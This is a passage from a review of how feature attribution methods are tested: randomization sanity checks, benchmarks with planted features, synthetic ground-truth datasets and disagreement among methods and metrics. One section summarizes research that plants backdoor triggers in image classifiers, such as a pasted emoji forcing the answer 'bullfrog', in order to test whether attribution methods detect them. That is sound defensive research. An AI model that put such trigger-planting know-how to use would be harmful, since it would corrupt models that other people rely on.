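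SHAP values for individual sentences avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effect of setting each feature to zero, counting only features active in the sentence. With the linear probe, the average correlations were still weak, at 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction. They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of a change in sentiment. When they added an opinionated clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only opinionated word, it scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion causes changes that are too small to detect, spread across many features.

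One could test whether the SHAP values describe the probe accurately by altering the features and measuring the probe's output instead of GPT-2's. For the linear probe, SHAP values for individual sentences would be certain to pass this test, as interventional values were in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment.

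## Tests that randomize the model or its labels

Randomization tests keep the input and change the model, unlike removal tests, which change the input. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if replacing the weights with random numbers leaves an attribution unchanged, the attribution cannot reflect anything the network learned. The test needs no known correct answer, but it checks only a necessary condition. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

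### The original tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized a trained network's weights in three ways: all at once, layer by layer from the output layer down until no learned weights were left ("cascading" randomization), and one layer at a time with the others left alone. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on over 95 per cent of the training examples. A network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

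The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomized in 17 blocks. The others were small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomization with four measures: the rank correlation of the pixels' signed scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map (HOG), and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

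Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights, and with shuffled labels guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, so someone judging maps by eye could mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

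Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why some maps barely change

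Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply by the input, which explains the divided result. For a digit that covers a fifth of an image with a zero background, multiplying the pixels by two different sets of random numbers centred on zero gives two maps. In both maps, the background scores zero and every ink pixel has a larger absolute score. The rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98 if signs are ignored and zero if they are kept.

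This can happen even when both maps are correct. If the random numbers are the weights of two linear models, each map divides its model's output among the pixels exactly right, with a blank image as baseline. Both models get their whole output from the ink, so both maps should show its outline.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplier from Integrated Gradients, and the SSIM between the original and randomized maps fell by about half. They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. There, randomization changed the scores with or without the multiplier, and the typical similarity was close to zero. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent it, and positive and negative terms cancel, so the scores don't preserve an outline of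 the input. They checked only about ten inputs of each kind, but the same method can evidently look insensitive to randomization on images and sensitive to it on text.

Guided backpropagation has a different problem. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, analysed a network with one hidden layer. If $w_i$ is the weight vector of hidden unit $i$ and $r_i$ the signal that comes back to it, the method returns

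$$\phi = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0] \, \max(r_i, 0).$$

The first condition keeps only weight vectors that have a positive dot product with the input $x$. When the weights are random and there are many units, the components of these vectors perpendicular to $x$ cancel and the components along $x$ add up, so the map approaches a copy of the input. An ordinary gradient also keeps the negative $r_i$, which reverse about half of the vectors. The components along $x$ then largely cancel too, and the map resembles noise.

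Some versions of LRP pass back only positive contributions. According to Zheng and colleagues, an earlier paper, *When Explanations Lie* (2019), showed that this amounts to multiplying by one non-negative matrix after another, which makes different starting points converge. Suppose each layer multiplies the relevance of two neurons by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After three layers, a starting vector of (1, 0) becomes (14, 13), and one of (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). The map is therefore nearly the same for any class, and randomizing the top layer makes little difference because it only changes the starting vector.

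These derivations predict the failures without relying on any similarity measure, which makes the failures more credible. Zheng and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the maps show the input information the network uses in its decision and are not scores for the pixels. But by the theorem, the map for a random network with many units shows the whole input, so a user cannot learn from the map alone what training added.

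### When the right answer would not change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can determine the test's outcome. A correct map for a network trained on MNIST highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. If the two maps match, the cause may be the image rather than the attribution method.

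They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which digits were cut. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture, then trained one network to name what was added and another to name the digit. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the espresso example, its map covered only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

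The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores for a whole test set. These examples are enough to refute Adebayo and colleagues' statement that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", at least for guided backpropagation, but they don't show that the method is dependable on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands. Guided backpropagation's map for this network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with random weights, so a radiologist could not tell from either map whether the network had learned anything.

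Yona and Greenfeld focused on random weights, but their objection also applies to shuffled labels. A network that has memorized a wrong label for each digit must still predict that label from the digit, because the background is blank in every picture. A correct map would therefore still cover the digit.

### Top-down randomization and noise

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) begins with two kinds of test that rank attribution methods differently. In a removal test that blurred the highest-scored patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But cascading randomization ranks guided backpropagation below those last three methods.

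The conflict alone doesn't show which test is flawed. Removal tests are biased toward smooth maps, as Song and colleagues found with ROAR and ROAD, and several of Binder's co-authors had helped develop LRP. Binder's team makes stronger arguments about the randomization itself.

Cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake surface, no layer above them can, so a correct map gives the patch a low score both before and after the layers above are randomized. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a correct attribution shouldn't have changed much either.

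Strong signals also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of channels is five times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron through random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 6 per cent chance of contributing more. The parts of a photograph that activate the lower layers most will therefore usually still dominate the map.

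They also argue that noise alone can produce a good score, because two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM close to zero, the best possible result in this test. In Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, the average SSIM between a gradient map and random noise was 0.0003. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore pass. Gradients in deep networks look much like noise, so a low similarity score may reflect their noisiness as much as their dependence on the weights.

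Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the result only as "a binary test" of whether randomization has any effect, not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One, the "smooth" version, averages each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the two networks. It also randomizes layers from the bottom upwards. Averaging removes much of the noise that had favoured gradients. The similarity scores for gradients rose strongly as a result, while those for guided backpropagation barely moved. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removed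 explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

The "efficient" version compares no maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after full randomization:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{randomized}) - \xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. If 70 per cent of the scores fall in one of four bins and 10 per cent in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads them evenly, it rises to 1.39, and $q$ is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so its explanation should look more disordered.

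By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If someone shuffles a linear model's weights among its features, the gradient map can change completely while its histogram stays the same, so $q$ is zero. An edge detector also gets zero, so the measure cannot distinguish a method that follows the model exactly from one that doesn't use it. In some of Hedström and colleagues' own experiments, LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below randomly generated scores.

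They also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the smooth version 0.53 to 0.69, and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.74. Each revised version beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by less than the margin of variation. These ratings measure how consistent the results are, so a test could score well and still rank the wrong methods highest.

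### Recent practice

Researchers still use the test routinely, and its result depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares an image classifier's built-in maps before and after full randomization. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests failure, but the overlap between their highest-scored tenths was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. For two unrelated maps with scores spread randomly between 0.8 and 1.2, it is about 0.99.

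Other papers have adjusted the procedure in response to the criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after randomizing every layer and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on a weather-forecasting network, uses five random networks and also compares each map with the raw input, which shows directly whether two maps are alike because both copy the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also cites the criticisms but randomizes only the last three layers. One of its methods, SplitLRP, gave almost identical maps before and after randomization, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Because the lower layers were intact, this could mean that the method ignores the weights above them, or that much of the network's response was unchanged.

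### What a pass and a fail show

Failing a randomization test counts against a method if three conditions hold: the randomization changed what the model computes, a correct attribution would also have changed, and the similarity measure could have detected the change. Whether the second condition holds depends on the target property. If the scores should be slopes, those for a trained network and a random one should be almost unrelated, so guided backpropagation's failure counts against it. If the scores should divide the output among the inputs, some resemblance is expected on images with a blank background, so the unsigned results for Integrated Gradients are weak evidence against it. A failure that meets all three conditions rules a method out for jobs that depend on what the network learned, such as debugging.

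Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way. If a programmer reversed the sign of every score a method produces, the refused loan applicant would be told that debt had helped, but the correlation between the maps before and after randomization would not change. Flipping every map left to right wouldn't change the correlation either, although the map for the Pomeranian might then highlight the wall.

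*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats random networks as a null hypothesis, so that a finding about a trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than what the same analysis finds in random ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Other null models, such as partly trained networks, can test narrower claims. The paper calls correcting such false findings "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well, and a comparison with random networks doesn't determine which is right.

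## Tests with a known answer built in

An experimenter who controls the data can design it so that a successful model must use particular features, then check whether an attribution finds them. This test goes further than a comparison with random networks, but it has a ground truth only if the trained model works as the experimenter intended.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that natural data makes a poor test of attribution methods. In their example, most of the cancer cases in a set of X-rays come from a specialist centre that stamps the time in a corner of each image. A network could learn the stamp, the tumours or both, so nobody can say whether a heat map that ignores the stamp is wrong. Stamping every positive image doesn't settle the question, because the network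 may still rely on the tumours.

They solve this by weakening the relationship between the original images and their labels. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a mark to the images whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. When $r$ is 0.5, the new labels are independent of the original images.

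Suppose a model trained on such data labels 95 per cent of held-out images correctly. Let $u$ be the share of images for which its answer would change if someone added or removed the mark. On the other images it is right half the time, so

$$0.95 \le u + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - u), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u \ge 0.9.$$

The model must therefore use the mark on at least nine images in ten. With 200 test images, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the chance of getting 190 or more right by guessing alone is below $10^{-43}$.

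A model can also use the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model may classify an image as negative because the top edge is clean. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere a mark could have appeared. They also checked an earlier benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background of each photograph matched the animal, a dog or a bird. The benchmark assumed that a correct attribution would highlight only the background. But a network trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy from the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so the assumption might not hold.

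The coin-flip argument applies to the model's decisions and constrains its raw score less tightly. Suppose a network's score is 4 with the mark and −4 without it, plus an amount between −1 and 1 that depends on the rest of the picture. Every decision is correct and depends on the mark, but up to a fifth of the score comes from elsewhere. An attribution that divides up the score could therefore correctly assign as little as 80 per cent of it to the mark.

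### Saliency maps, attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, using random labels and one of five marks: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. For the about 70 networks that passed 95 per cent accuracy, they measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell in the region where the mark could be. A perfect map would score close to 100 per cent, and a random map would score the region's share of the image area.

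SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69 per cent on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. None of the methods, which also included gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently came close to 100 per cent. Stray influences on the score probably can't explain SHAP's 31-point shortfall. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME, for example, can hide an existing watermark but can hardly construct a missing one.

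They also raised $r$ towards 1, which makes the birds more useful to the network. For a perfect classifier, they calculated that the mark's Shapley value should be at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, or 90 per cent when $r$ is 0.6. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the mark fell as $r$ rose, as it should, and gradients stayed in the predicted range for the watermarked images. With other marks, even SHAP's attributions showed no such trend. That result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the calculation divides up the network's accuracy, whereas SHAP divides up the network's output for one image.

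For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention, a component of many language models that gives each word a weight and combines the words' internal vectors in proportion to those weights. People often read the weights as attributions. The researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks were over 97 per cent accurate, so they must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 10.3 per cent of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

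In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review and were uninformative in the other. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6 per cent. The network processes each review in both directions before it computes attention, so the vector for "beer" may already encode that "the" came before it. The network could then use the article by attending to "beer", which would explain the result and is a good reason not to treat attention weights as scores for words.

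Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those, did much better. In the first set of reviews, their selections were nearly optimal, except for one model that mostly picked the opening words of each review along with some articles. In the harder version, the models again selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially when the selector learned by reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

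### When the answer comes from the data

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the model uses the same mark that predicts the label. When data contain suppressor variables, a model can also use features that don't predict the label by themselves. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tests this case with 8-by-8-pixel images. A pattern that depends on the class occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class occupies the upper left and upper right. A linear model can use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left, but the ground truth includes only the pixels of the class pattern.

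The measure is the probability that a random pixel from the class pattern gets a higher score than a random pixel from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 100 datasets, the Pattern method and three related methods came close to 1 when the classes were easy to separate. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP came in between. The shuffling methods and LRP even scored the lower left corner, where only the class pattern appears, much lower than the upper right, where it is absent.

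The winners had an advantage because, on linear data, the Pattern method estimates the pattern that defines the correct answer. The model uses the upper right corner, so LIME's low score doesn't show that it misdescribed the model.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contain a T, an L or both, each made of four blocks, on a background of plain noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In two tasks the shapes have fixed positions. In a third their position and rotation vary. In a fourth both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they are both bright, both dark, or one bright and one dark. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on three types of model.

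One of their measures is the share of total attribution that falls on the correct pixels. Another asks how far the attribution would have to move to match them:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance moved}}{\text{largest distance in the image}}.$$

The largest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map with all its attribution 9 pixels from where it belongs still scores 0.90, even though its share on the correct pixels may be zero. The two measures therefore need to be read together.

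No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two of the methods that had done well on linear images, still did well on the linear task and did best on the fourth task, but they did worse when the shapes moved. Smoothing the background lowered most methods' results. On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods in the third and fourth tasks.

The edge detector's success is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it seems, because smoothed noise contains few edges and the detector therefore finds little except the shape. It would produce the same map for a network that had learned nothing. Smoothing also makes neighbouring pixels vary together, which turns the pixels around a shape into suppressors. A network can use them to cancel the noise behind the shape, and a method that correctly attributes importance to them scores lower.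 Clark and colleagues consider this the right outcome because they want attributions to identify features related to the class. They concede that a model may use only part of a shape, and that in the third task the shapes stood out more than objects usually do in real pictures.

### Backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted such rules in networks trained on ImageNet by pasting a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changing its label. A smiley emoji made one network predict "bullfrog" for 95.8 per cent of the new photographs it was pasted into. The four pasted triggers worked between 92 and 98 per cent of the time. Intervention guarantees the known answer here, since anyone can paste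 in the trigger and watch the network's answer change.

Casper and colleagues ran 16 off-the-shelf attribution methods on two networks, using 100 photographs with triggers, and calculated the correlation between each attribution map and a mask of the trigger's position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values and two other methods that alter the input were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The test gave the methods an advantage by using images that contained the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have.

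The test could also penalize a correct map, because a mask records where the trigger is but not how much each of its pixels matters. The trigger is a square of 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Suppose the network recognizes the emoji by its eyes and mouth, which fill a quarter of the square. A map that marks only those pixels has a correlation of 0.48 with the mask, while a map that fills the whole square scores 1. Occlusion covers whole patches, which tends to produce solid blocks, so part of its lead may come from the shape of the mask.

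### Features that the network generates itself

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues keep a trained network fixed and search for input patches that affect it in a prescribed way, instead of training a network to use a chosen feature. They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels of one patch until it activates class A. They adjust a second patch to activate class B while leaving the score for A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. The second patch is then a null feature for class A and should get no credit for that class.

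Similar searches produce three more tests. In the first, two patches each activate a different class, and the map should move from one patch to the other when the user switches classes. In the second, a single patch activates one class and has no effect on another, so the maps for the two classes should differ. In the third, either of two patches is enough to produce the same output, and the attribution should be shared between them.

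| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | Two patches, two classes (lower) | One patch, two classes (lower) | Either patch enough (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| IBA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
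| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and IBA adds noise inside the network to find the region the network needs for its prediction. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation are the most trustworthy on the first two tests, and that only Grad-CAM also does well on the third.

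The last column reproduces the guarantor rule in an image. Extremal Perturbation does worst there because it searches for a region that preserves the prediction, and one patch is enough, so selecting only one is correct for that objective. Guided backpropagation does best, but Khakzar and colleagues warn that a method can credit both patches simply because it highlights everything.

Their guarantee is only approximate, since removing a patch that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7 per cent on average. The search also controls only the effect of adding or removing the whole patch. If one pixel in the patch raises the score for class A by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, but the pixels' correct attributions are 1 and −1, so highlighting both in a map that ignores signs would be correct. The gradient inside a null patch can also be nonzero,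 so the 0.84 in the table is not an error if the attributions are meant to be slopes.

### Scenes with known parts

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-drawn scenes of three to ten coloured objects and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so a good map should change with the question even when the picture stays the same. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. The paper uses two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains.

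For complex questions, Arras and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they provide several masks. If the question is how many other things are the same size as the brown sphere, the relevant objects could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the objects that match it, or everything the network had to check. They compared ten methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons. For each method, they tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and, after seeing the benchmark results, reported whichever did best.

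Khakzar and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the network uses the intended object. Arras and colleagues had already argued that the plain grey background contains no information. That rules out the most obvious alternative, but an object's shadow, which falls outside its outline, also reveals something about its shape.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid the problem by measuring what the network uses. They draw 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find how much the beak matters to a network, they draw the same bird without a beak and record the drop in the score. Birds with missing parts also appear in the training data, so the altered picture is not an out-of-distribution input. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the attributions of the five parts and the measured drops, the test of correctness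 reports

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \rho),$$

which is 0.5 on average for a random ranking.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and averaged their scores for correctness, completeness (by which they mean covering all the parts that matter) and sensitivity to the class in question. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and so works much as an attribution map suggests, did best overall. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. All the methods were weak on correctness. They often found the important parts but could not reliably rank them. This may instead be because five separate scores are too simple a description of the network, as Hesse and colleagues also suggest. For example, if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one at a time may make it seem that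 neither matters.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended this design to other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then traced each outline to produce a time series of distances from the bird's centre. Removing the wings from the drawing changes the series to match. They also made tabular data with three features. The next table shows the overlap between attributions and measured effects, where 1 is perfect and a dash means they didn't test the combination.

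| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (Shapley values for stretches of time), better version | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE (local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

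The networks' accuracy matters less here than in Zhou and colleagues' test. The time-series model had an F1 score of only 0.63, but the ground truth is what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

The gradient's 0.980 on tabular data follows almost directly from the design. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is the change in output when it drops by one step, which is nearly a slope. The labels depend on whether

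$$0.5 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_1\big) + 0.25 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_2\big) + 0.125 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\big)$$

exceeds 0.6. At (1, 0.2, 0.2) the sum is 0.62, of which $x_1$ contributes 0.5 and $x_2$ about 0.08. But the first curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so one step down in $x_2$ changes the sum about 60 times as much as one step down in $x_1$. If the network follows the formula, the benchmark's correct answer is that $x_2$ matters far more. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compared the input with a baseline of zero, would favour $x_1$. Their lower scores reflect a different question.

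The silhouette results depend on the measure. LIME has the least overlap with the measured effects, but it ranks first, at 0.932, on a second measure of whether relevant pixels outrank random ones. Gradients score 0.500 on that second measure, which is chance level. LIME worked on segments that separated the bird from the background, so it put its scores on the bird but often on the wrong part. The results also depend on the settings. Kernel SHAP used 25 samples per silhouette and LIME used 1,500, so Kernel SHAP's result may reflect the small number of samples more than it reflects Shapley values.

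### From planted cues to natural ones

Developers want to find cues that nobody planted, and those may be harder to detect. A planted smiley emoji is compact and easy to see, and Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn backdoors particularly strongly. A natural cue may be faint, spread over the image, or mixed with legitimate evidence.

Zhou and colleagues directly tested the effect of a mark's faintness. They trained networks on five strengths of each mark, such as watermarks in type from 7 to 15 pixels high, while keeping the region the same. SHAP was better at finding the more visible watermarks. This is worrying because developers most need help with faint cues, but the other combinations of method and mark showed no consistent trend.

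Rankings can also change between easy and more realistic tasks, as Gjølbye and colleagues found when they moved PatternLocal from synthetic pictures to brain scans. Hesse and colleagues, however, found that giving their birds more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This suggests that irrelevant visual detail has little effect on the results, but it doesn't test cues that a network learns to combine with others.

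Defenders of these benchmarks don't claim that a method that succeeds on them will also succeed elsewhere. Hesse and colleagues compare their bird benchmark to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism to gain control, and recommend using natural images as well. Zhou and colleagues call their tests "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. If a method misses a cue that the network depends on almost entirely, a developer has little reason to trust the method when the network depends on a cue only partly.

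This argument is sound when the planted case is easier for the method, and not just for a person looking at the picture. LIME works with patches of similar colour, so it may find a field of snow but miss a stripe of shifted colour that cuts across many patches. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM are at a disadvantage with small bird parts but may do well with large objects. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the risk that someone might reject a suitable method because of a benchmark that doesn't resemble the real task.

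To reduce that risk, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. A hospital worried about time stamps could shuffle the labels on its own X-rays, add faint stamps that predict the new labels, train a model on these images, and see whether the method highlights the stamps. If it doesn't, its failure to highlight stamps in the real model is no evidence that the model ignores them.

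## Disagreement among methods and among metrics

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often got conflicting answers. The interviewees counted it as a conflict if two methods gave different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19), ordered the top features differently (18), or ranked two particular features, such as salary and credit score, in opposite orders (16). All but one thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the scores, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales.

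### How far apart the methods are

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. If $T_k(\phi)$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest absolute scores, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(\phi) \cap T_k(\phi')|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if its position and sign both match. The other two measures are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods rank in the same order.

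Under the lender's original formula, the refused applicant's Shapley values are −0.4 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.5 for late payments. The gradients are 0.04, −0.10 and −0.5. With $k = 2$, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, because both methods rank debt and late payments highest and give them negative scores. Rank agreement is 0 because the methods put these two features in opposite orders, though neither method is wrong. Over all three features, the rank correlation is 0.5, and two of the three pairs of features are in the same order.

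Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients) to tabular data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they computed it for the top five of the seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, and random rankings would have an average agreement of 0.71.

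Disagreement was greater on news text. Among the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but either method in the first pair disagreed with either in the second. That is what one would expect if the first pair estimates slopes and the second divides up the output. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, and suggested that complex models make methods more likely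 to give "differently false explanations". This assumes that there is one true explanation. But slopes and shares of the output differ even for logistic regression, where both can be calculated exactly.

In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations chosen to conflict. When they saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7 per cent. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent paper, five had no clear way to decide, and two would turn to a metric. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of training the model. This changes the model so that the explanations agree, but leaves open which question they answer. Using a metric seems a better way to settle disagreements, provided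 that different metrics agree with each other.

### Testing the metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where a good test should lead different raters to similar rankings. They treated each image as a rater and asked whether a metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

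$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0.

The study compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on one network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 test images. Two of the metrics removed pixels, starting from the highest-scored or the lowest-scored, and a third correlated each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything under 0.65 as unreliable. Leaving out the edge detector lowered the maximum to 0.37.

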